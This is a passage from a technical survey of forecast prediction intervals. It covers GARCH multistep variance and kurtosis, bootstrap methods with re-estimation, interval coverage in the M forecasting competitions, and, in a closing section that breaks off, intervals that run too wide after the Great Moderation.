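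| Days ahead (n) | Standard deviation of that day's return | Standard deviation of the total change | Total change, variance held at V | Tomorrow's standard deviation × √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.66% | 0.80% |
| 5 | 0.79% | 1.78% | 1.48% | 1.79% |
| 20 | 0.75% | 3.47% | 2.95% | 3.58% |
| 60 | 0.70% | 5.74% | 5.12% | 6.19% |
| 250 | 0.66% | 10.88% | 10.44% | 12.64% |

The square-root rule in the last column gives intervals that are nearly right for a few weeks and 16% too wide after a year. The shock eventually stops affecting the forecast variance of a single day's return, but it still raises the variance of the total change, which includes the extra variance from the first weeks.

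That permanence is right only if the turbulence affects the lasting part of the series. Pellegrini, Ruiz and Espasa (2011), in *Prediction intervals in conditionally heteroscedastic time series with stochastic components*, study a series made of a slowly wandering level plus temporary noise. When only the noise has a changing variance, distant intervals should return to their constant-variance width. A GARCH model fitted to the differenced series gives intervals that never return to that width, and the usual residual checks do not detect the problem.

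In their simulations, the differenced model's coverage was only modestly less accurate than that of the model with separate components. In one design with known parameters, the coverage of its 95% intervals was off by 1.3 percentage points on average at 24 steps, compared with 0.5 points for the model with separate components. At one step the two were almost equal, at 1.3 and 1.2 points, while intervals from a constant variance were off by 2.7 points.

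### Forecast errors of an autoregression

Many series also have a conditional mean that depends on the past. In a first-order autoregression with coefficient a, repeated substitution gives the forecast error k steps ahead as

e(t+k) + a·e(t+k−1) + … + a^(k−1)·e(t+1).

GARCH shocks are not independent, since a large one raises the variance of the next. They are still uncorrelated, because each has mean zero whatever came before it. Writing s²(k) for the variance of the forecast error,

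s²(k) = a²s²(k−1) + v(k), with s²(1) = v(1).

Hlouskova, Schmidheiny and Wagner (2002), in *Multistep Predictions from Multivariate ARMA-GARCH Models and their Value for Portfolio Management*, derive the same recursion for several series at once, with matrices in place of a and v.

Suppose the shocks in the first section's autoregression, with a = 0.8, have a GARCH variance with ω = 0.05, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85. The long-run variance is still 1, but recent shocks have raised next period's variance to 2.

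| Steps ahead | Expected shock variance | Standard deviation of the forecast error | Half-width, ±1.96 | Half-width with constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.77 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 3.52 | 2.51 |
| 7 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 4.28 | 3.19 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 1.98 | 3.89 | 3.27 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.67 | 3.27 | 3.27 |

With a constant variance, the interval can only widen as the horizon grows. Here it widens for seven steps and then narrows, because the shock variance falls enough to outweigh the accumulation of further shocks.

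Hlouskova and her co-authors tested whether such formulas matter to an investor who models monthly returns but adjusts a portfolio every quarter. They estimated 66 models on six regional stock indices and compared portfolios based on correct three-month forecasts with portfolios that wrongly used the one-month forecast. From 1992 to 2001, the correct forecasts gave higher returns for 79% of the models, and the average gain across all 66 was 0.34% a year. This is weak evidence of a general advantage because the gain is small, the test covers a single decade, and the models share the same data.

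### Why the interval stops being Gaussian

The half-widths in the last table use the Gaussian multiplier 1.96. That is exact one step ahead if z is Gaussian, but not beyond.

Let h be next period's variance, which is known, and let m be the expected variance of the period after that. The return two steps ahead is a Gaussian z multiplied by a standard deviation that depends on next period's shock:

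σ²(t+2) = ω + αh·z²(t+1) + βh.

For a Gaussian z, z² has mean 1 and variance 2. So σ²(t+2) has mean m = ω + (α + β)h and variance 2α²h². The expected value of its square is therefore m² + 2α²h². By the kurtosis formula from the section on British inflation, the shock two steps ahead has

kurtosis = 3(m² + 2α²h²)/m² = 3[1 + 2α²h²/m²].

In the example, α = 0.10, h = 2 and m = 1.95, so the kurtosis is 3.06, close to 3. The kurtosis is well above 3 only when the variance reacts strongly to the last shock. For an ARCH(1) model with ω = 0.5, α = 0.5 and h = 2, m is 1.5 and the kurtosis is 5.7. Averaged over the possible values of σ²(t+2), the coverage is then 94.4% for the nominal 95% Gaussian interval and 97.7% for the 99% interval.

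The error of the autoregressive forecast has heavier tails than the second shock alone. It contains both shocks, and a large first shock adds directly to the error while also raising the variance of the second. Working out the fourth moment of a·e(t+1) + e(t+2) gives

kurtosis = 3 + 6αh²(2a² + α)/(a²h + m)²,

which is 3.32 in the example. Setting a = 0 recovers the earlier formula.

Alexander, Lazar and Stanescu (2021), in *Analytic moments for GJR-GARCH (1,1) processes*, give formulas for any horizon and for shocks that are not Gaussian. For a single future return, the kurtosis is that of z multiplied by E(σ⁴)/[E(σ²)]², so it always exceeds the kurtosis of z from the second step on. Applied to the pound's coefficients on a day of average variance, the formulas give:

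| | Kurtosis, Gaussian shocks | Kurtosis, the pound's fitted t |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's return | 3.00 | 4.45 |
| The return on day 20 | 3.27 | 5.17 |
| The total change over 20 days | 3.39 | 3.76 |

The last row reflects two opposing effects. Random future variance makes the tails heavier, while adding up many returns brings the total closer to Gaussian. With Gaussian shocks, the kurtosis of the total rises at first and later returns to 3. With heavy-tailed shocks, it can fall from the start.

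The total return can also be skewed when the shocks are symmetric. In the model that Alexander and her co-authors study, a negative shock raises the variance more than a positive one of the same size. A bad first day therefore makes later extreme returns, including further large losses, more likely than an equally good one does. A symmetric interval for a month's return would then be wrong even if each day's shock were symmetric.

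### Correcting the multiplier from the moments

If the forecaster knows the moments of the forecast error, a formula can adjust the Gaussian multiplier. Bollerslev and Baillie (1992), in *Prediction in dynamic models with time-dependent conditional variances*, derived these moments for ARMA models with GARCH(1,1) shocks. They used them in a Cornish–Fisher expansion, a series that approximates the quantiles of a distribution from its moments. For a symmetric distribution with kurtosis K, the expansion up to the fourth moment is

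multiplier ≈ q + (q³ − 3q)(K − 3)/24,

where q is the Gaussian multiplier. The correction changes sign at q = √3, the same half-width at which a slightly changing variance stops raising average coverage and starts lowering it. It is −0.07 for each unit of excess kurtosis at the 80% level, +0.07 at 95% and +0.39 at 99%.

Their empirical example was the uncertainty around expected exchange rate depreciation. For the pound, the 20-day change in the last table has a standard deviation of 2.95% and a kurtosis of 3.76. The 95% multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.01 and the 99% multiplier from 2.58 to 2.87, so the 99% interval extends 8.5 percentage points to each side of the forecast instead of 7.6.

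The expansion works only for small departures from the Gaussian. For a Student t shock with 5 degrees of freedom, whose kurtosis is 9, it gives a 99% multiplier of 4.92, but the correct value is 3.12. Adding terms from higher moments cannot fix this error, because the distribution has no finite sixth moment.

Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2006), in *Bootstrap prediction for returns and volatilities in GARCH models*, also object that the forecaster has to assume a distribution for z to compute the moments, and that the formulas are hard to extend beyond GARCH(1,1). Bollerslev and Baillie pointed out that their intervals ignore uncertainty about the estimated parameters.

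### Simulating the future from the residuals

Resampling avoids the moments altogether. The forecaster lets the fitted model generate many possible futures, with shocks taken from its own standardized residuals:

1. Estimate the mean and variance equations, compute the standardized residuals and subtract their average.
2. Draw one residual at random and multiply it by the known standard deviation for the next period. This is the first future shock.
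3. Add the shock to the conditional mean to get a simulated value. Put both into the mean and variance equations to get the mean and variance of the following period.
4. Draw another residual and continue until the horizon is reached.
5. Repeat the whole path many times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated values at the horizon as the limits.

In the GARCH example with h = 2, a first draw of −1.5 gives a shock of −2.12 and a next variance of 0.05 + 0.10 × 4.5 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.20. A first draw of 0.2 gives a next variance of 1.76. Averaging over many such paths accounts for the randomness of the future variance without a formula for it. If the residuals are skewed, the simulated values are too.

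One step ahead, the method reduces to the residual quantiles of the exchange-rate section.

This version keeps the parameters at their estimates. To include parameter uncertainty, the forecaster has to re-estimate the model on artificial series. Thombs and Schucany (1990), in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregression*, did this for autoregressions as an alternative to assuming Gaussian shocks. They generated each artificial series backwards in time from the last observed values, so every series ended with the same values as the real one.

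A GARCH process cannot be run backwards in this way. The bootstrap for ARIMA models that Pascual and colleagues published in 2004 removed the need for this, because only the simulated future has to start from the real data. Their 2006 extension to GARCH keeps the ARIMA steps set out in the calculated case and adds one, which recomputes today's unobserved variance for each new set of parameters. After re-estimating the model on an artificial series, the forecaster applies the variance equation to the original returns with the new parameters and simulates forward from the resulting variance. Because this step uses the real returns, the simulated intervals are still wide after a turbulent week and narrow after a calm one.

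### Coverage with and without re-estimation

Pascual and colleagues simulated 1,000 series for each case from a GARCH process with the same coefficients as the example above. They generated 1,000 future values for each series to measure the coverage of its forecast intervals. These are the results for series of 300 observations.

| Shocks and nominal coverage | Steps ahead | Gaussian multiplier | Resampling, parameters fixed | Resampling with re-estimation |
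|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 95% | 1 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| | 20 | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Student t (5), 99% | 1 | 97.7% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| | 20 | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Exponential, 99% | 1 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| | 20 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 98.0% |

With Gaussian shocks, the plain formula does as well as either bootstrap, even 20 steps ahead, where the errors are no longer exactly Gaussian. With the other two distributions, the formula's coverage is too low, and more data does not help. With 3,000 observations, its intervals 20 steps ahead still cover only 97.4% to 97.7%, while both bootstraps reach 98.7% to 98.9%.

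The paper shows the t results at 99% because all the methods did about equally well at 95%. That similarity surprised its authors, but it agrees with the calculated case.

Re-estimation makes little difference for symmetric shocks, because the next shock contributes far more to the forecast error than the parameters do (quantified in the next section). It matters most for the exponential shock one step ahead, where it raises coverage from 97.6% to 99.0%. An exponential shock has its highest density at its lowest possible value, so if the estimated variance is slightly too small, the lower limit rises into this dense region and many outcomes fall below it. With the parameters fixed, 1.44% of outcomes fell below the interval, nearly three times the intended 0.5%. Re-estimation varies the lower limit, which reduced this share to 0.13%. Total coverage is then correct, but the misses are unbalanced,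 with 0.85% of outcomes still above the interval.

Intervals for the future variance itself depend much more on the parameters. Next period's variance would be known exactly if the parameters were, so all its uncertainty comes from estimating them. Two steps ahead, with 300 observations, nominal 95% intervals for the volatility covered 58% of outcomes when the parameters were held fixed and 92% when they were re-estimated. With 3,000 observations, coverage was 77% and 94%.

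Re-estimating a GARCH model a thousand times used to be slow. In *Computationally Efficient Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Returns and Volatilities*, Chen, Gel and colleagues (2011) use the ARMA form of squared GARCH returns, which least squares can fit quickly. Their method cut computing time by up to a factor of 100.

For an ARCH(1) process with Gaussian shocks and 300 observations, their 20-step intervals had 94.8% coverage with re-estimation and 94.9% without it, compared with 94.5% for the method of Pascual and his co-authors. But the limits come from a quantile of the squared return, so they are symmetric around zero and cannot reflect skewness in returns.

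Re-estimation also cannot undo a biased estimate. Least squares tends to underestimate the coefficient of a highly persistent autoregression in small samples, so artificial series generated from the low estimate are not persistent enough. If the true coefficient is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.90, the estimated standard deviation 20 steps ahead is 24% too small. A nominal 95% interval with Gaussian shocks would then cover about 86%, even if it were centred correctly. In *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series*, Clements and Kim tried three corrections for this bias, all of which gave better intervals than the uncorrected bootstrap.

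### When the residuals are not independent

The bootstrap draws residuals one at a time at random, which assumes that the standardized shocks are independent and identically distributed. It also assumes that the mean and variance equations are right, since the simulation runs on them, but it does not assume that the shocks are Gaussian. In the Tinbergen Institute discussion paper *Bootstrapping GARCH Models Under Dependent Innovations*, Beutner, Schaumburg and Spanjers (2024) cite several studies of financial series in which the skewness or kurtosis of the shocks changes predictably over time.

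Their remedy is to draw the residuals in blocks. The forecaster cuts the series of standardized residuals into overlapping blocks of, say, 20 days, then draws blocks at random and joins them until the artificial series is long enough. The residuals keep their original order within each block, so a period of heavy tails stays together.

The variances of each artificial series must then be recomputed from the drawn shocks. Beutner and his co-authors argue that a simpler design, which keeps the fitted variances in every artificial series, fails even when the shocks are drawn in blocks. How precisely the data determine a GARCH coefficient depends on how heavy the shocks' tails are on the dates when the variance is most sensitive to that coefficient. Fixing the variances breaks the link between the tails and that sensitivity.

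They simulated two processes whose tail weight changes over time, and measured how often nominal 90% confidence intervals contained the true α, with 5,000 observations:

| Shocks | Single draws, new variances | Blocks of 20, new variances | Blocks of 20, fixed variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student t with changing degrees of freedom | 85.0% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| A modified Gaussian with changing kurtosis | 93.8% | 90.7% | 93.8% |

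Ignoring the dependence can make the intervals too narrow or too wide. Using blocks corrected most of the error in both cases, and the exact block length mattered little. In an application to European emission allowances and the dollar–euro rate, the two designs gave noticeably different confidence intervals for the next day's variance.

These are intervals for parameters and variances, not for returns. A forecaster could also draw blocks for the future shocks, but a randomly chosen block need not start in the same state as the market today. The first simulated shock would still come from the pooled residuals, so when the shape of the shock distribution changes over time, the one-day interval would have the same fault as one built from residual quantiles. Blocks do improve the estimates of parameter uncertainty and of the joint behaviour of several future shocks. *Block Bootstrap Prediction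 Intervals for GARCH Processes* (Beyaztas and Beyaztas, 2020) applies a block method to returns as well as volatilities. In simulations and on the yen–dollar rate, they found it as good as existing methods or better, and faster.

### A bootstrap for a GARCH model combined with a neural network

Forecasters now also use neural networks for the variance equation, which once more makes re-estimation computationally demanding. In *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, Parrella and Wu (2026) fit GARCH and two related variance models, then feed the estimates into a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The network outputs the standard deviation for the next day.

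The target is realized volatility, the standard deviation of the daily returns over the next 5 or 20 days. Parrella and Wu simulate 2,000 future paths, compute the realized volatility of each and take percentiles. They do not retrain the network on artificial series, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about its parameters. To offset the undercoverage they expect, they make two changes. They draw the future shocks from the residuals instead of a Gaussian distribution, and they widen the intervals by an amount taken from past misses:

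1. Build intervals for a run of past dates with the same method.
2. For each date, record how far the outcome fell outside its interval, as a share of the interval's width. A hit counts as zero.
3. Take the 95% quantile of these shares.
4. Extend the new interval on both sides by that share of its own width.

If the quantile is 0.1, an interval from 0.5% to 1.5% becomes 0.4% to 1.6%. The recorded shares are never negative, so the adjustment can widen an interval but not narrow it.

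The tests used four American stock indices from 2020 to 2025, with estimation windows of one and two years and both horizons, for 16 combinations. One version of the hybrid uses an average of recent returns as its conditional mean, and the other uses an ARMA model.

| Method, nominal 95% | Average coverage | Lowest coverage of the 16 | Width relative to GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, Gaussian shocks | 88.5% | 79.3% | 1.00 |
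| Hybrid with recent average, Gaussian shocks | 91.1% | 87.6% | 1.34 |
| The same, with both changes | 92.5% | 89.8% | 1.44 |
| Hybrid with ARMA mean, Gaussian shocks | 85.6% | 75.4% | 0.84 |
| The same, with both changes | 88.6% | 78.7% | 0.97 |

The typical error of the ARMA hybrid's point forecasts was 5% below that of GARCH, while the recent-average hybrid's was 11% above it. The recent-average hybrid gave better intervals than the ARMA hybrid, but most of its better coverage comes with wider intervals, and the two changes add only 1.4 points to coverage.

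The table also does not compare the network with GARCH on equal terms, because Parrella and Wu applied the two changes only to the hybrids. A GARCH model with residual draws and the same widening might have closed part of the gap.

All the intervals still cover too little on average. Parrella and Wu attribute this partly to the missing parameter uncertainty, which fits the earlier finding that intervals for volatility need re-estimation far more than intervals for returns do. The widening is also based on little data. In their simulations with 250 observations and a 20-day horizon, the past intervals span only the last 50 days, enough for only two non-overlapping outcomes. The network was trained on those days, so its past misses are probably smaller than its future ones.

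## Forecasting competitions: 95% intervals that cover far less

In the simulations of Pascual and colleagues, the forecaster knew the form of the equation that generated the data, and coverage of returns stayed within about two points of nominal. Forecasters in competitions don't have that knowledge. The organisers collect hundreds or thousands of real business and economic series, withhold the last values of each, and compare the forecasts with those values. The best known are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982 with 1,001 annual, quarterly and monthly series.

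### Coverage on withheld data

In *Confidence Intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) measured how often observations in these 1,001 series fell outside their intervals. The share was close to the intended one in the data used for fitting, but much higher among the withheld values for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, gives detailed coverage figures for exponential smoothing, which forecasts the next value by a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast. His version allowed for seasons and for a trend that gradually flattens. He withheld the last 6 values from each annual series, 8 from each quarterly series and 18 from each monthly series, and forecast them all from a single date. His overall coverage figures pool these forecasts across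 series and horizons.

His Gaussian 95% intervals covered 78.2% of outcomes for the 1,001 series and 79.1% for a standard subsample of 111. He breaks down the subsample as follows.

| Series | Number of series | Forecasts | Coverage, multiplier 1.96 | Coverage, multiplier 4.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 | 1,528 | 79.1% | 95.8% |
| Annual | 20 | 120 | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| Quarterly | 23 | 184 | 71.7% | 95.7% |
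| Monthly | 68 | 1,224 | 80.3% | 95.9% |
| Under 20 fitted observations | 17 | 110 | 57.3% | 82.7% |
| Over 60 fitted observations | 43 | 754 | 79.8% | 95.4% |

Forecasts from the same series are not independent, but the standard error of the 79.1% coverage would be under 4 points even if each series counted as only one observation. Gardner cites a study by Ed Lusk and Moncef Belhadjali in which ARMA models also had about 80% coverage on the same 111 series, so the shortfall is not limited to exponential smoothing.

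Coverage also depends on the horizon. For the 1,001 series, it was 86.2% one step ahead and 71.8% six steps ahead. It rose to 77.2% at seven steps, partly because the annual series, whose coverage is lowest, have no forecasts beyond six steps.

Better formulas, derived from explicit statistical models, still gave intervals that were too narrow. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) derived such intervals for a whole family of smoothing methods and applied them to the first competition's data and to M3, a later round with 3,003 series. Rob Hyndman reports in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a 2014 post on his blog Hyndsight, that the nominal 95% intervals in this study covered between 71% and 87% of the held-out values.

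### What non-Gaussian shocks cannot explain

If the conditional mean and variance are correct, a 95% Gaussian interval covers at least 74% of outcomes whatever the distribution of the shocks, by Chebyshev's inequality. Coverage of 71% is too low for non-Gaussian shocks alone to explain, so the mean or the variance must also be wrong.

The same inequality shows by how much at least. If the forecaster states a standard deviation s and the forecast error is e, then

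P(|e| ≥ 1.96s) ≤ E(e²)/(3.84s²).

A 29% miss rate therefore requires E(e²) to be at least 0.29 × 3.84 = 1.11 times s². The root mean square error must then exceed the stated standard deviation by at least 5.5%, and it can be that small only if every miss falls exactly on the limit. If the errors are Gaussian, 71% coverage means that the true standard deviation is 1.85 times the stated one, and 87% coverage means that it is 1.29 times the stated one.

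If the errors have a single-peaked distribution, the floor is 88.4%. Hyndman's whole range lies below it, and so do Gardner's averages.

### Estimated parameters

Chatfield lists five reasons why intervals are too narrow. The errors may not be Gaussian, and the forecast may depend on forecasts of other variables. The forecaster may have chosen the wrong model, must estimate its parameters even if the model is right, and may face a change in the model in the future. Non-Gaussian errors reduce coverage only slightly at the 95% level, as the calculated case showed, and methods that use only the series itself do not need forecasts of other variables.

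The effect of estimated parameters is of order 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Take a first-order autoregression with coefficient a, estimate â and shock variance σ². The one-step forecast error is

e(t+1) + (a − â)y(t).

In a long series the variance of â is about (1 − a²)/n, and the average of y² is σ²/(1 − a²). If â is roughly independent of the last value, the error in â adds the product of these, σ²/n, to the variance of the forecast error, which becomes about σ²(1 + 1/n).

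Least squares chooses â to make the residuals small, so their average square is about σ²(1 − 1/n). The forecast error variance, about σ²(1 + 1/n), is therefore about 1 + 2/n times the residual variance. This gap and chance error in the estimated standard deviation together reduce the coverage of a Gaussian 95% interval by about 0.5/n, which is half a percentage point with 100 observations, one point with 50 and 2.5 points with 20. Each further parameter reduces coverage by about another 0.23/n.

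Estimation error cannot be the main cause of a 16-point shortfall, because coverage would then improve steadily in longer series. Gardner's intervals covered 80.0% with 20 to 29 fitted observations and 79.8% with more than 60. Coverage was much lower only in series with fewer than 20.

Errors in estimated parameters matter more when the forecast multiplies them. Hyndman's example is a random walk with drift, a series whose changes are independent shocks around a constant average. If the shocks have variance σ², the average of n past changes has variance σ²/n. A forecast h steps ahead multiplies the error in that average by h, so the total forecast variance is hσ²(1 + h/n). After 50 changes, the standard deviation 40 steps ahead is 34% larger than it would be if the drift were known. A 95% interval that treats the drift as known therefore covers 86% of outcomes.

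Besides the bootstrap with re-estimation, a forecaster can draw a set of parameter values from their approximate distribution, simulate a future with those values, and repeat. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) do this in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*.

### A model chosen on the same data

Searching for a model uses up data too, but the usual formulas don't account for it. Suppose a forecaster with 50 observations tries 20 predictors, none of which has any effect, and keeps the one that fits best. In half of these searches, the chosen predictor's squared t-statistic is at least 4.5. Including that predictor then lowers the residual variance by at least 4.5/50 = 9% and raises the forecast error variance by at least 9%. The 95% interval covers at most about 93%, even though the final model has only one extra coefficient.

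Some mistakes in choosing a model reduce coverage more than others. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, simulated series of 120 observations and chose the number of lags with the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. It picked the right number in 72% of series from a one-lag autoregression and 53% of series from a three-lag one. With Gaussian shocks, using three lags instead of one barely reduced coverage. Nominal 80% intervals one step ahead covered 78.1% of outcomes, compared with 78.7% for the right model.

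Misjudging whether a series returns to its mean is much more serious. When Lee and Scholtes fitted an autoregression to a random walk, which does not return to a mean, the 80% intervals ten steps ahead covered only 67.5%. When they treated an autoregression with coefficient 0.85 as a random walk, the intervals were too wide and covered 91.6%. It is often hard to tell from the data which model is right. The standard Dickey–Fuller test failed to reject a random walk in about 70% of the samples from that autoregression.

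This choice also determines whether long-range intervals are usable. Under exponential smoothing, the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead is σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²], where α is the weight on the latest observation, so it grows without limit. For a series that returns to its mean, Lee and Scholtes found that nominal 80% smoothing intervals had 89.0% coverage at ten steps. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu note in *Long-Term Prediction Intervals of Economic Time Series* that smoothing intervals often become too wide to be informative at long horizons, while ARMA-GARCH intervals are often too narrow.

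Chatfield warns against preferring an interval just because it is narrower. He describes two models that fitted one series about equally well. The model without a fixed mean gave much wider intervals, which were more realistic because the series rose sharply at the end.

*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), from the statistics blog Free Range Stats, simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations from one ARIMA model. When the software was given the number of lags and differences, coverage was just below nominal. When it had to choose them, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap widened with the horizon. Real data can leave even more doubt about the model, because in these simulations the software was still searching within the right family.

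Chatfield cites an example from David Draper in which the model family was uncertain. Draper compared ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their forecasts often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally all that an interval includes, made up only about 20% of the overall predictive variance. An interval that includes only that fifth uses a standard deviation too small by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24, so with Gaussian errors a nominal 95% interval would cover about 62%.

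### Changes after the fit

A series may also stop behaving as it did in the fitting period. Chatfield gives the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War as examples. In one quarterly series from Gardner, the trend changed drastically soon after the first forecast, and the Gaussian intervals contained only three of the eight withheld values. If the level of a series shifts by one standard deviation and the forecasts do not adjust, a 95% interval covers 83% of the values.

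Such a change does not show up in the residuals beforehand. The residuals also get smaller the more closely the model fits the past. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) recall that early forecasters wrongly assumed that the model with the best fit would also forecast best. In the airline experiment from the first section, the standard deviation of the forecast errors was about twice that of the residuals, and the ratio was even larger for the neural networks with more parameters, which fitted better.

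Gardner's coverage of 79.1% corresponds to a smaller ratio, about 1.56 if the errors are Gaussian. The competition data do not show how much of that ratio comes from a poor choice of model and how much from later changes in the series. In series of 50 or more observations, estimating the parameters of a model with few coefficients adds only a few hundredths to the ratio.

### Intervals from past errors

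One response is to measure the errors at each horizon instead of deriving them from a formula. In the simplest version, which Chatfield says often works reasonably well, the forecaster fits the model once, computes its errors one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on within the fitting data, and uses a separate standard deviation for each horizon. Gardner's Gaussian intervals were built this way, and they still covered only 79.1%. One weakness is that the errors come from the data used to fit the model. With a short series, the standard deviations are also unreliable at long horizons and may even fall as the horizon grows, so Chatfield suggests smoothing them over neighbouring horizons.

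Gardner kept these standard deviations but replaced 1.96 with 4.47, the Chebyshev multiplier for 95%, which made the intervals 2.3 times as wide as the Gaussian ones. Coverage rose to 95.8% because the larger multiplier happened to offset standard deviations that were too small, not because the errors had the worst-case distribution that Chebyshev's bound allows for. The offset was uneven across forecast horizons. Over the 1,001 series, the intervals covered 98.6% of outcomes one step ahead, where they were wider than necessary, and 93.3% six steps ahead. Chatfield objects that intervals widened in this way may be of little use except to show that the future is very uncertain.

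He prefers the Gaussian formula at a nominal level of 90% or 80%, which avoids the far tails. This makes the shape of the error distribution matter less, but it doesn't correct a standard deviation that is too small. Gardner's Gaussian 90% intervals covered 72.9% of outcomes, a shortfall of 17 points, which is slightly larger than at 95%.

Rolling the forecast origin produces genuine forecast errors. William Williams and Michael Goodman proposed the idea in 1971, when the computation was still a burden. Lee and Scholtes use this version:

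1. Fit the model to the first 30 observations, forecast h steps ahead and record the error.
2. Move the 30-observation window forward by one date, fit again and record the next error.
3. Continue to the end of the series. With 120 observations and h = 1, this gives 90 errors.
4. Add the quantiles of these errors to the new point forecast. Alternatively, use their mean and standard deviation with a Gaussian multiplier.

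Rolling errors reflect every source of past forecast error, so a wrong model widens the interval and a persistent bias shifts it. When Lee and Scholtes added a bias of one standard deviation to every forecast, the formula's 80% intervals covered 59.5% of outcomes one step ahead, while intervals from rolling errors with a Gaussian multiplier covered 79.3%. For the two misjudged series at ten steps, coverage was 67.5% and 91.6% with the formula and 72.8% and 76.8% with rolling errors.

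Those last two figures are still below 80% because ten-step errors overlap, so 120 observations contain few independent ones. Lee and Scholtes consider the method fairly robust up to ten steps with more than 120 observations, but most of Gardner's series were much shorter. At the 95% level, only two or three of 90 errors lie beyond each limit, and the method's advantage over the formula was smaller.

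The method also assumes that the errors keep the same distribution over time, so the forecaster has to remove trends and seasonal patterns first. It guarantees coverage only on average. The width does not respond to the latest observations, so errors from a turbulent period leave the intervals too wide in a calm one. The recorded errors also cannot reflect a change that begins after the last of them. The Gaussian multiplier makes the intervals wider still when the shocks are skewed. For exponential shocks, nominal 80% intervals one step ahead had 86.7% coverage with the multiplier and 78.1% with the quantiles of the errors.

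### Averaging over models

Rolling errors measure how one model has failed. Averaging over models instead adds the disagreement between candidates to the interval. If model i has weight w(i), forecast m(i) and variance v(i), and the weighted average forecast is M, the variance of the combined forecast distribution is

Σ w(i)v(i) + Σ w(i)[m(i) − M]².

The first sum is the usual uncertainty given a model, and it makes up about a fifth of the total in Draper's oil example. The second sum is zero only if all the models agree. In Bayesian model averaging, the weights are the probabilities of the models given the data.

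An interval from averaged models can be too wide if the models disagree strongly. Suppose two models have equal weight and a standard deviation of 1, and their forecasts are 4 apart. The combined variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so a Gaussian 95% interval extends 4.38 to each side of the midpoint. If either model is right, this interval covers 99%. The combined distribution has two peaks, and its 2.5% and 97.5% points lie only 3.64 from the midpoint. Averaging can also leave an interval too narrow, because it does not account for models outside the candidate set.

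Averaging the limits of several intervals does not account for the disagreement between the forecasts. Free Range Stats' *Forecast Combination* (2016) questions whether averaging can help if the original intervals are already too narrow, and instead takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit of two models. Free Range Stats' *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* reports that, in tests on the competition series, coverage was acceptable at 95% but too high at 80% for monthly data.

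### The M4 competition

The M4 competition of 2018 asked entrants for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, describe its 100,000 series:

| Frequency | Number of series | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | 23,000 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 |
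| Hourly | 414 | 48 |

A complete entry needed nearly 1.3 million intervals. The organisers ranked entries by the interval score, divided by the average size of each series' seasonal changes so that large and small series counted equally. They also reported how far each method's coverage was from 95%, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*.

The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that the two entries with the most accurate point forecasts both set their 95% intervals correctly, and that the organisers knew of no earlier method that had. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. The runner-up combined forecasts from standard methods, using weights based on the features of each series. It used a separate model for its intervals, which were centred on the combined point forecast, according to *M4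 methodology*. A simpler entry, which took the median of the interval limits from four standard models, ranked sixth for intervals.

The size of the collection gave these methods an advantage over Gardner's. An entrant could withhold the end of every series, forecast it, and learn from many thousands of outcomes how wide the intervals should have been, whereas a single series of 120 observations gives 90 overlapping errors. Castle and colleagues withheld data this way while developing their entry. Pretrained models, covered in a later section, extend the idea to series outside the collection.

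Learning the interval width from other series works only to the extent that the new series resembles them. Coverage over a whole collection is also an average, so it can be exactly 95% even when the intervals for some series miss far more than 5% of the time.

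## US macroeconomic forecasts after the mid-1980s and in the pandemic: intervals too wide

Intervals in the forecasting competitions covered too little because their standard deviations were too small. Intervals can instead be too wide when a series becomes calmer but the forecaster still estimates the variance from data that include the turbulent years. US growth and inflation became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. In *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Clark (2009) expects that an interval for growth in 2007 would be far too wide if it used a single variance estimated over 1960–2006. An interval for 2009 that used a single variance estimated over 1985–2008 would probably be too narrow, because volatility rose again in the recession.

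### How slowly a constant variance adjusts

Suppose the true standard deviation halves at the start of 1985, from 1 to 0.5, and the shocks are Gaussian. A forecaster who estimates one variance from all quarters since 1961 enters 1985 with 96 quarters of data from before the change. The 70% interval is therefore twice as wide as it should be at first, and covers 96% of outcomes.

New data narrow the intervals only gradually. After 12 years the estimated variance is (96 × 1 + 48 × 0.25)/144 = 0.75, which still gives 93% coverage. After 24 years, coverage is 90%, because the turbulent half of the sample still contributes four-fifths of the average variance.

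Estimating from only the last 20 years helps, but slowly. Coverage is still 90% after ten years and reaches 70% only when the last turbulent quarter leaves the window. Having no turbulent quarters in the window is then a disadvantage if volatility rises again.

### Coverage in real time

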